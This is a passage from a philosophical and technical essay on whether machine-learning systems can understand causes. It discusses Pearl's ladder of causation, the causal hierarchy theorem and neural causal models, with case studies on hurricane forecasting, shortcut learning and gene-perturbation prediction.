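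The pattern in this example is causal, but unification does not obviously require causal patterns. A unificationist can even handle the flagpole case without mentioning interventions. A pattern that derives heights from how people make and put up poles accounts for the height of every pole, including those in the dark. A second pattern that derived heights from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding any new conclusions.

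An account like this makes it easier to attribute understanding to neural networks, since a rule that covers many cases also compresses them. But it does not help much with the hospital example, where the same four recovery rates compress the records equally well whether the treatment helps or harms patients.

Peter Lipton argued in a 2009 essay that we can have understanding without any explanation. He identified understanding with the kinds of knowledge that explanations give us, such as knowledge of causes or of what is necessary, and then looked for other ways to get that knowledge. One of his examples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true,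 so heavier bodies don't fall faster. Lipton thought that this argument lets us understand why the acceleration of falling bodies must be independent of their mass, although we don't learn from it what makes them fall.

In another example, the boxer Baker has agreed to lose to Able in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Someone who has heard only about the deal understands something about why Able won, even though the deal did not cause the win.

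Khalifa accepts that these are cases of understanding, but argues that a correct explanation would always provide more of it. A fan who knows about both the deal and the punch understands the result better than one who knows only about the deal. Strevens rejects Lipton's conclusion and holds that all scientific understanding requires explanation. Either way, the boxing match is also a problem for the sceptic's opening premise. The fan with inside information has grasped that Able's win did *not* depend on the punch, so understanding can also include knowing what makes no difference.

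### Theorems have no causes

Pure mathematics has nothing to intervene on, yet mathematicians distinguish between checking each line of a proof and understanding why the theorem is true. Few would say that this understanding requires knowledge of causes.

AI systems now prove major theorems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, ranked the theorem as the year's most important result in the field so far. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For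 a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Many terms then cancel, which makes the determinant much easier to compute. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

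Blind search could in principle find a proof, so producing one is not conclusive evidence of understanding the theorem. But VP ≠ VNP involves no causes for a model to represent, so anyone who denies that these systems understand it needs a reason other than their lack of a causal model.

### What-if questions without interventions

Interventionists have a reply that keeps much of their theory. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explores the idea that an explanation must still answer what-if questions, but the answers need not describe interventions. "Dependence" in the opening premise would then include mathematical as well as causal dependence.

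Königsberg is a good example of this. If the town had built another bridge between two of the areas that had three bridges each, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. Woodward counts the builders' influence on the arrangement of bridges as causal. But the arrangement does not cause the walk to be possible in the way a spark causes a fire, because nothing further has to happen once the extra bridge is there.

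In other cases, nobody could intervene even in principle. Given Newton's laws of motion and a suitably generalised law of gravity, the orbits of the planets would be unstable if space had more than three dimensions, so their stability seems to depend on the number of dimensions. We can also ask what would happen to the theorem about the permanent if we put the minus signs back. We would then have the determinant, for which the corresponding claim is false. A correct proof must therefore use the absence of those signs somewhere, and a person who understands the proof should be able to find the step that would fail if they were restored.

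With this reply, the sceptic abandons the claim that all understanding is causal, and so can no longer conclude that a system without causal knowledge understands nothing. The sceptic now has to argue case by case. The argument still applies to recovery in a hospital, because doctors can give or withhold the treatment and we want to know what difference that makes. It does not apply to theorems, or to the hole in Freeborn's torus, which follows from the geometry.

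The reply also removes the simplest way to tell which direction an explanation runs. "If the shadow were 16 metres long, the pole would be 8 metres tall" is a correct answer to a what-if question, as long as the sun stays where it is. We used interventions to show why this answer does not explain the pole's height, and without them we need another reason. Woodward suggests one for Königsberg. The builders' decisions determined the arrangement of the bridges, and they are also correlated with whether the walk is possible. That correlation makes sense if the arrangement explains why the walk is impossible, but it would be an unexplained coincidence if the impossibility explained the arrangement.

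This gives the right answer for the bridges, although Woodward admits that it assumes non-causal explanation follows the same principle as causal inference. Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, dispute his broader view that the direction of causation and explanation is based on patterns of statistical independence.

Non-causal understanding can also be less useful in practice. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* notes that we value causal knowledge because it helps us control our surroundings. Euler's result can save people from looking for a route that doesn't exist, but the link between orbits and the number of dimensions doesn't let anyone change either.

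### What a fitted system represents

Even if the sceptic limits the argument to cases like recovery, where the dependence is plainly causal, it still rests on the premise that a system fitted to input-output pairs represents only correlations. This premise is not true by definition, because it draws a conclusion about what the system now contains from how it was made.

The training pairs can come from an experiment. A network fitted to the records of a randomised trial at the hospital would correctly predict a recovery rate of 0.70 if everyone were treated and 0.60 if no one were. The network that gave the misleading rates of 0.58 and 0.72 was trained by the same method and differed only in the source of its data.

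Observational data can contain clues about causal direction. Woodward points out that a pole stays the same height while the sun's angle changes during the day. Height and angle are therefore statistically independent, whereas the length of the shadow varies with the angle. This suggests that height and angle are the causes and the shadow is the effect. Machine learning researchers have developed related methods for just two variables. One method checks whether the relation between the variables fits the distribution of the supposed cause more closely than chance would explain, which would suggest that the supposed direction is wrong. On water levels along the Rhine, where the level upstream affects the level downstream, it found the right direction about 75% of the time. Such methods rely on assumptions that can fail, and they can't distinguish between the two hospital stories, which produce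 identical tables.

A network may or may not use such clues. Two networks could learn from the same measurements of flagpoles, one predicting the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and the other predicting the height from the shadow and the angle. Both could be perfectly accurate. The first would still predict the shadow correctly if somebody sawed two metres off the pole, but the second would wrongly predict a shorter pole if somebody shortened the shadow with a barrier. Neither network needs to represent its inputs as causes. The sceptic can fairly say that the first gives good answers about interventions only because a person chose its inputs well.

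This supports a weaker version of the premise, that fitting data does not *guarantee* that a system represents causes, which the hospital example already proves. The sceptic's conclusion requires the stronger claim that no fitted system represents causes, and that is an empirical claim about trained networks. Researchers can work out what to look for by analysing the word "understanding", but to find out whether trained networks have it, they have to examine the networks' internal workings and test them under interventions, as some have begun to do.

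Researchers have been wrong before about what networks must do. Freeborn recounts that they once predicted, on theoretical grounds, that a network with far more capacity than its data needed would mostly memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that networks able to fit completely random labels still predicted well when trained on real ones, so a network's ability to memorise its data did not show that it had done so.

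## The argument from the ladder of causation

If Pearl's argument from the ladder of causation works, it establishes the sceptic's stronger claim without anyone having to examine a network. Some questions about causes can't be answered from observational data alone, so a system built only from such data can't have found the answers there, however large it is and however well it predicts.

### Three levels of question

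Each level of the ladder has its own notation:

- Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among the cases where we observe x. For example, what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if we set X to x. Will a headache go away if the patient takes an aspirin?
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. A patient took an aspirin and the headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin?

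A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations. If we can work out what sales would have been at twice the price, we can work out what they will be if we double it, and observing is the special case of an intervention that changes nothing. Pearl holds that information from a lower rung isn't enough to answer questions on a higher one. A shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too, but not how customers would react to a doubled price, unless the price once doubled under the same market conditions.

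In the same 2018 paper, Pearl placed deep learning on the level of association, next to textbook curve fitting. Some researchers rejected the comparison, arguing that curve fitting maximises fit, while deep learning is designed to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training examples). Pearl replied that the objective function, the score that training is meant to improve, makes no difference. In his view, a system that optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside the data stays on the level of association.

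Pearl was blunter that year in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. He said that deep learning was stuck on associations, and that it was a "mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are not enough for reasoning about interventions. He was still impressed, because he had not expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

### Coins that give the same data

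Two coins are enough to check the mathematical part. Let X and Y each come up 1 half the time, and let them agree in 90% of tosses. Both are then 1 in 45% of tosses, both are 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mixed results has 5%. At least three structural causal models produce these figures:

- In the forward model, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
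- In the backward model, Y is the fair coin and X copies it with probability 0.9.
- In the hidden-coin model, nobody records a third fair coin, H. X always equals H, and Y copies H with probability 0.9.

Setting X to 1 by hand replaces the equation for X and leaves the others unchanged. In the forward model, Y copies the new value, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In the backward model, Y is a fair coin whatever value X is set to, so the probability is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the hidden-coin model, where Y depends on H and not on X.

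Suppose we train a network, or any other learner, on a billion recorded tosses. All three models produce records with the same statistics, so training has the same result, apart from chance variation. The network therefore gives the same number for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) in all three cases, although the correct answer is 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the model. Changing the objective function would not help, because any score calculated from the records is also the same in all three cases. Pearl is right that the records alone can't determine the answer.

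The records do rule out some answers. In 45% of tosses both coins were 1, and in another 5% X was 1 and Y was 0. Setting X to 1 would have changed nothing in these tosses. We don't know what Y would have been in the other half, where X was 0. If Y would have been 1 in none of those tosses, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.45, and if it would have been 1 in all of them, it is 0.95. More tosses would let us estimate these two limits more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together.

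Knowing that X lands before Y would rule out the backward model but leave both 0.9 and 0.5 as possible answers. Recording more variables sometimes helps, as it did with the flagpole, but not always. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with one in which Y affects Z and Z affects X. If every link copies correctly 90% of the time, the two chains give identical records of all three variables. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the chain that starts at X, and 0.5 in the chain that starts at Y.

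### What experiments leave open

We could settle the question about the coins by setting X to 1 many times and watching Y. Some counterfactual questions, though, would remain open even after every possible experiment.

Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U unrecorded. In one model, Y := U, so X has no effect on Y. In the other, Y := X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The table gives Y in each model and the value Y would have had if X had been reversed.

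| X | U | Y := U | If X had been reversed | Y := X xor U | If X had been reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, Y equals 1 half the time, whether we leave X alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Setting Y doesn't affect X in either model. So the two models give the same probabilities for every observation and every intervention. But suppose we saw X = 1 and Y = 0, and want to know what Y would have been if X had been 0. If Y := U, then U was 0 and Y would still have been 0, but if Y := X xor U, then U was 1 and Y would have been 1.

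Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models like this to describe a medical treatment, with X for treatment and Y for survival. In one model, the treatment makes no difference to anybody, while in the other it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Under either model, a randomised trial would find 50% survival in both arms. Because no patient can be in both arms, the trial can't show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have survived without it. Courts have to decide such questions. Pearl notes that in a civil case, the defendant is responsible if the injury would probably not have happened but for what the defendant did.

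Counterfactuals can matter for future decisions too. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine patients who choose between an AI physician and a human doctor. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, against 80% of those who choose the human. A trial then shows that 89% would survive if everyone went to the AI and 94% if everyone went to the human, so the records were misleading. But the best policy is to give each patient the physician they would not have chosen, which raises survival to 95%. Patients who prefer the AI would have a 98% chance of survival with the human, and those who prefer the human would have an 85% chance with the AI, against 80% with the human. Researchers could discover this from a trial that recorded patients' preferences before assigning them, but not from one that only compared the two arms.

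### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Their theorem covers structural causal models without loops whose recorded variables each take finitely many values. Suppose that every model of a system's recorded variables that matches the true model on all observations also matches it on all interventions. Intervention then "collapses" to association for that system, and we could work out every causal effect from passive records. Counterfactuals collapse to interventions if every model that matches the true one on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals.

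According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the levels almost always remain distinct, in the sense that the set of models for which any collapse happens has measure zero. Measure generalises length and volume. A single point on a line has no length, so if we pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability of getting exactly ½ is zero, even though ½ is a possible result. Similarly, if we draw a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its levels collapse is zero.

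The qualifier "almost" is needed only for the gap between interventions and counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard (2021) show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that intervention never collapses to association. Counterfactuals do collapse to interventions in a few models, for instance if X is a fair coin and Y always equals X. Setting X to 1 then always gives Y = 1, and setting it to 0 always gives Y = 0, so the results of interventions determine what would have happened in any single toss. If Y copies X only 90% of the time, they no longer determine this, because the share of tosses in which Y would have equaled X under both settings could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9.

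The proof constructs a rival to the true model that produces the same records. If some recorded variable affects another, the rival can use one hidden variable to generate all the recorded variables, as the hidden coin does, which removes the effects between them. If none does, the rival adds an effect that never shows up in the records.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of this, adapted here to patients. Each patient has trait A with probability ½ and, independently, trait B with probability ½. Patients are treated if they have both traits or neither. Those with A recover with or without the treatment. The treatment would also cure patients who have only B, but they never get it. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from ½ to ¾.

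The amount of missing information depends on the system. Specifying which of the three coin models is right takes less than two bits. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which the missing information grows with the square of the system's size n, even with infinite observational data. As n grows, a description of all the observational answers can stay the same length, while a description of the interventional answers needs on the order of n² bits. This is a worst-case result, so the gap may be much smaller in other systems.

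Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. Much of their field concerns when observational data are enough once we add some assumptions, as with adjustment in the hospital. The theorem also concerns whole levels, so the data may settle some particular question about an intervention, but they can't settle all such questions.

We also have no reason to think that real causal models are a random sample of the possible ones. They might all belong to a small and convenient class. Ibeling and Icard mention a known example in which observational data are enough to learn the whole model, provided that every effect is linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes. But it is difficult to know whether a real model belongs to such a class. They prove that no assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual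 conclusions from observations and experiments is statistically verifiable. That is, no test can both keep the risk of wrongly accepting the assumption within a fixed limit and, given enough data, become practically certain to accept it whenever it is true. An expert may still have good reasons for the assumption, but they have to come from something other than such a test.

### More powerful networks

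*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that making a neural network larger does not let it escape the limit, even though neural networks can approximate practically any function. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model with a neural network in place of each equation. Each network computes one variable from the values of its direct causes and random noise. For any structural causal model of the kind the theorem covers, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three levels.

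So networks can represent the right answer, but they can represent wrong ones equally well. Xia and colleagues show that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. For almost any true model, some neural causal model fits the observational data perfectly but is wrong about interventions. In the coin example, one neural causal model would reproduce the forward model and another the hidden-coin model. Both would fit the records perfectly, so the training score would give no reason to prefer either.

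To solve this, Xia and colleagues give the networks a causal graph. Each network then receives only the variables that the graph allows as its causes, and two networks share noise only where the graph allows a hidden common cause. This makes some effects identifiable, meaning that every model that has this graph and fits the data gives the same value for the effect. To test whether an effect is identifiable, they train two copies of the model on the same data, pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest. If both copies end up with the same value, the data and the graph together determine the effect.

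In the coin example, suppose the graph has an arrow from X to Y and allows a hidden common cause. With ideal training, one copy would give 0.95 for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) and the other 0.45, the limits we worked out above. If the graph excludes a hidden common cause, both copies would give 0.9.

Xia and colleagues tried this on eight graphs, four of which had an identifiable effect. They ran 20 trials per graph, each with 10,000 simulated cases. The gap between the copies shrank towards zero in the four identifiable cases and stayed large in the others, including a graph just like the one with the arrow and the hidden common cause. They also compared their method with a naive network that fits the same data but treats P(y | x) as P(y | do(x)). As the number of cases grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000, both methods fit the data better, but the naive network still got the effect wrong, except on the one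 graph where the two probabilities are equal.

The experiments used small simulated systems with binary variables, and the researchers supplied the correct graph every time. They show that gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, can estimate causal effects once somebody has provided the assumptions. They do not test whether a network could find the assumptions itself.

### From the theorem to the verdict

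The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from a certain kind of data. To draw a conclusion about deep learning from it, Pearl must also assume that networks learn only from passive observation and that their design includes no causal assumptions. Both premises fairly described a typical image classifier in 2018, but a deep learning system need not satisfy either.

A network can also learn from the records of a randomised trial, as in the hospital example. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their own table of the ladder, put supervised learning on the level of association but reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, on the level of intervention. Deep networks had learned to play Atari games this way by 2013. Text is another exception, because people write down what they know about causes. Pearl revised his view of language models for this reason in 2023.

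Even with data from interventions, the gap between interventions and counterfactuals remains, and a trial of aspirin doesn't show what a ban on cigarettes would do. Pearl specifically complained in 2018 that no learning machine could answer questions about interventions that were new to it. To apply what it learned from one intervention to another, a system still has to assume something about what stays the same.

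The other condition, that no assumptions enter through the design, is harder to assess. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data. Most of these preferences have nothing to do with causes. A preference for simple models, for example, would not favor either the forward or the backward coin model, because they are mirror images. But designers can build in a bias about causes, as Xia and colleagues did with their graphs.

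A causal bias doesn't remove the limit. A learner that assumes X drives Y, with no hidden causes, will answer 0.9. This is correct if the forward model produced the data and wrong otherwise, and no number of recorded tosses would reveal the mistake. A statistician who has only the records faces the same limit, so if the theorem proved that networks cannot understand causes, it would prove the same about people in that position.

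The theorem therefore supports the sceptic's weaker premise, as the hospital example did, but much more generally. Even so, a network trained on observational data might represent causes correctly because its bias happens to suit the world. Freeborn's criteria concern what a system's model contains and how the system uses it, so they would not disqualify a network for being lucky in this way. Someone who thinks that understanding requires good grounds for the model would probably disagree.

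### Pearl's replies

Pearl could answer that he never left these conditions out. Xia and colleagues quote a passage from *The Book of Why*, his 2018 book with Dana Mackenzie, in which he says that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions if they have no causal model and learn only from data on the ladder's first level. This limited claim is correct, and it is much narrower than the remark in the interview that deep learning is stuck on associations. That remark was about what researchers were doing at the time and was not a mathematical claim.

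A different reply concerns where causal assumptions should come from. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, contrasts "data fitting" with "data interpreting". Data fitters believe that the data contain everything needed for a rational decision. Data interpreters use data to help work out the processes that produced them, and combine the data with models that people have made. Pearl himself gives a good argument for data fitting. Human knowledge of causes must have come from somewhere, and if evolution and culture extracted it from experience, a machine with enough experience might do the same.

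Pearl grants that this may be a valid account of evolution but thinks it a bad strategy for research. Evolution is too slow for many problems. When COVID-19 broke out, the data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to interpret them quickly using the epidemic models they already had. Existing causal knowledge also helps researchers choose which experiments are worth running. Wherever the knowledge comes from, a machine has to store it in a form that lets it work out the answers, and the ladder specifies what that form must contain. Finally, the answers are for people, who think in terms of cause and effect.

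These are sensible reasons for using the causal knowledge we have, but they are weaker than the 2018 claim because they concern what is practical and useful, not what is possible. The appeal to evolution was not a counterexample to the theorem, because animals act on the world as well as observe it, and those that act badly tend to leave fewer offspring.

Pearl also reports an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, about whether causal reasoning is just a special inductive bias within machine learning. Pearl instead sees machine learning as a supplement to causal inference. The dispute is partly about words, because the graph that Xia and colleagues give their networks is both a causal model and an inductive bias. But Pearl also made a practical point about systems meant to discover causal structure for themselves. He thinks the search is hard, and probably impossible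 without some prior idea of what to look for, so researchers should guide it with causal theory, which already specifies which features of a world make its structure easier or harder to discover.

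## What prediction without a causal model achieves, and where it fails

The ladder of causation does not limit how well a system can predict what it only observes. In the 2026 season, for example, a neural network trained on past weather predicted hurricanes' paths better than the physics-based models that forecasters had relied on for decades. Similar methods have failed badly in hospitals and biology laboratories, sometimes after excellent test results, and the failures have different causes.

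### Forecasting hurricanes from past weather

Weather services have long used both dynamical models, in which supercomputers solve the equations for moving air and heat, and statistical models, which relate a storm's behaviour to facts such as its location and the date. Like statistical models, AI models learn from data, but they use far more of it and can pick up much more complicated patterns, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

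WeatherNext, a model from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather without being given the equations of the atmosphere. Its input is a list of numbers describing the atmosphere at one moment, such as the temperature, pressure and wind at each point of a grid around the globe. In training, the network has to predict the list for a few hours later, with the correct answers taken from an archive of past weather. To forecast further ahead, up to 15 days, the system repeats this step, using its own output as the next input.

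Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, reports on a model that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model now produces 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. If the storm hits a town in 80 of them, forecasters can put the chance of a hit at about 8%. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of more than a day.

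The model also did well on storms that formed after Google DeepMind trained it. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the season's forecasts up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters can consult all the models. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as good as the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin.

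For Hurricane Lowell, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts varied a lot from one run to the next, which is a serious drawback for officials deciding whether to evacuate an island. Storm strength is also hard for learned models in general to predict. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency to underestimate it. According to Local 10, the European weather centre's AI model predicted strength less well in the 2025 season than a simple average of past storms would have.

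These systems also rely on physics indirectly, because physical equations helped produce their training data, though the networks don't contain them. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP, the news agency behind the eNCA article, that physics-based models built the baseline that the AI models trained on. Measurements from past decades don't cover every point of the globe, so weather centres use a physics-based model to fill the gaps.

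### Why the forecaster can do without causes

The three causal models of the two coins give the same prediction if we see that X is 1, but they differ on what happens if somebody sets X to 1. A storm forecaster only has to predict from observations, because people who board up windows and leave town in response to a forecast don't change the storm's path. In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, the doctors' response to the prediction changed how long the patients lived.

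The physical laws that govern storms also stay the same, so a pattern learned from old storms should hold for new ones. But the frequency of each kind of weather changes, which is covariate shift without concept shift. A strong El Niño brought a record number of hurricanes to the Pacific in 2026, and Google DeepMind's model still gave the most accurate track forecasts there in early September. Such a shift could still cause forecast errors if a storm were unlike anything in the archive.

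Weather models also benefit from inputs that contain most of what determines the next few hours of weather, with few gaps like the missing severity in the hospital example.

None of this shows how far to trust the model about interventions. Suppose engineers could cool the Gulf of Mexico by two degrees and asked how Isaias would then have moved. The model's answer might be good, since it would compute the storm's track forward from the cooler sea. But its record on real storms would be weak evidence for that answer, because in the archive a cooler sea usually comes with other differences in the weather.

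### Asthma, snow and grass

In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One system learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

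A neural network was the most accurate system in that project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. The asthma rule was easy to spot because the rule-learning system printed its rules. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody would have noticed. Caruana and colleagues later used a type of model that shows each variable's contribution separately, so doctors can find and correct an entry like the one for asthma.

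Asthma was a shortcut because it predicted survival only as long as hospitals kept giving asthma patients extra care. The pattern would have appeared again in new records from the same hospitals, so a test on held-out patients could not expose it. For this reason, Freeborn's claim that a system which relies on shortcuts compresses "noise rather than signal" doesn't fit the asthma rule well.

Image classifiers have used shortcuts too. Beery and colleagues (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained classifiers on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The classifiers did well on new pictures from the same cameras and much worse on pictures from cameras elsewhere. The paper also shows that a system could recognise a cow in a meadow and miss one on a beach. Grass is a shortcut, like the sofa in the cat photographs, and using it doesn't lower a network's accuracy on test photographs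 taken in the same sorts of places.

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures the classifier had used, only three did.

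These examples are old, and a current model would easily recognize a cow on a beach. More varied training pictures help because they break the link between cows and grass, but more records from the same hospitals would not have broken the link between asthma and intensive care.

### Equal scores, different models

A good test score can mislead even when the model has not learned a shortcut, because the data sometimes do not determine which model to use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

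One of their illustrations is an epidemic, and a version with simple numbers can be checked by hand. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, suppose each infected person infects β others per day and a share γ of infected people recover per day. The number of infected people then grows at the rate β − γ. Consider two sets of values:

- With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, people stay infectious for ten days on average.
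- With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, they stay infectious for two days.

The growth rate is 0.1 per day in both cases, so both models fit the early counts of infected people equally well. But the standard model of an epidemic implies that the largest share of the population infected at one time is

1 − (1 + ln R) / R

where R = β/γ is the number of people each case infects at the start. R is 2 for the first set of values and 1.2 for the second, which gives a peak of about 15% of the population or about 1.5%. A health service would prepare very differently for the two.

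D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of problem in deep networks. Image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order their training were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered photographs, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also did about equally well on the usual test but differed more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data, so a developer could not have used the usual test score to tell which network would work best with that camera.

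A causal model does not necessarily solve this problem. Both versions of the epidemic model are causal, with equations for infection and recovery, but they lack a measurement of how long people stay infectious. Doctors could get that measurement by following a few patients. With an image classifier, the missing measurement is often harder to identify, so developers have to test the model under the conditions in which people will use it.

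### Predicting the effects of switching genes on and off

Cell biologists often want to know what an intervention will do. They can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene, and then count RNA molecules to see how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a model that could predict the results would be useful.

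Several groups have built foundation models for this and other purposes. These are large networks trained first on general data, in this case RNA counts from millions of single cells, and then for a particular task. Some of their developers make strong claims about understanding. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the claim that one such model, Geneformer, "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics".

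*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with very simple methods. The first test used data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The test was repeated with five random splits.

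One baseline used no data on pairs and added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A doubles the amount of some RNA and raising gene B triples it, the baseline predicts six times as much when both are raised. Every deep model had a clearly larger error than this baseline, measured over the 1,000 most active genes.

Adding the separate effects of altering two genes cannot predict interactions, where altering both has an effect other than the sum. The experiment contained 5,035 interactions out of 124,000 possible ones. For these, the deep models were instead compared with a baseline that predicts no change from untreated cells. This baseline predicts an interaction wherever the two separate effects would add up to a large change, and it is often right, because most interactions make the joint effect smaller than the sum. None of the deep models found interactions better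 than this baseline did. For most genes, the predictions of three of the models did not vary with which genes the experimenters had altered.

The second test used single genes absent from the training experiments. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average result of the training experiments. The best method was a linear model first trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell type. Training on the large collections of unperturbed cells was only slightly better than using random numbers.

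The ladder of causation would lead us to expect this last finding, because collections of unperturbed cells contain observations, while the experiments contain interventions. But the simple baselines have no causal model either, so their success does not show that a causal model would have done better. The comparison also covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to be fair to the deep models, and asked the original developers to check their code.

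Two replies defend the deep models. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) attribute the models' poor results to the way the earlier studies measured error. Altering one gene leaves most others about as active as before, so a measure that counts all genes equally may hardly distinguish a good prediction from a prediction that nothing changes. Across 14 datasets, they found that deep models beat the average and the linear baseline on measures that do make this distinction, and in some cases also beat addition.

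In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) answer that every measure has drawbacks. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most emphasises the affected genes but never penalises a model for predicting changes that did not happen. Changing the measure can also put the deep models at a disadvantage. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as existing methods on ten datasets. Perturbed cells tend to differ from untreated ones in similar ways whichever gene the experimenters alter, and a model can get credit for predicting only this shared difference.

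The other reply is more relevant to what a model needs to know. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models at GenBio AI, a company that develops some of them. They too saw little benefit from foundation models on the dataset with the 124 pairs. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types, some foundation models did much better than the baselines. In one cell type, the best closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error.

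The method behind that figure gives each gene a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar genes get similar lists. To predict what happens when experimenters alter an untested gene, the method averages the measured effects of the tested genes with the most similar lists. The ten best embeddings all came from prior knowledge about genes, such as written descriptions and maps of which proteins interact. Some embeddings learned from RNA counts alone also beat the baselines, but by less.

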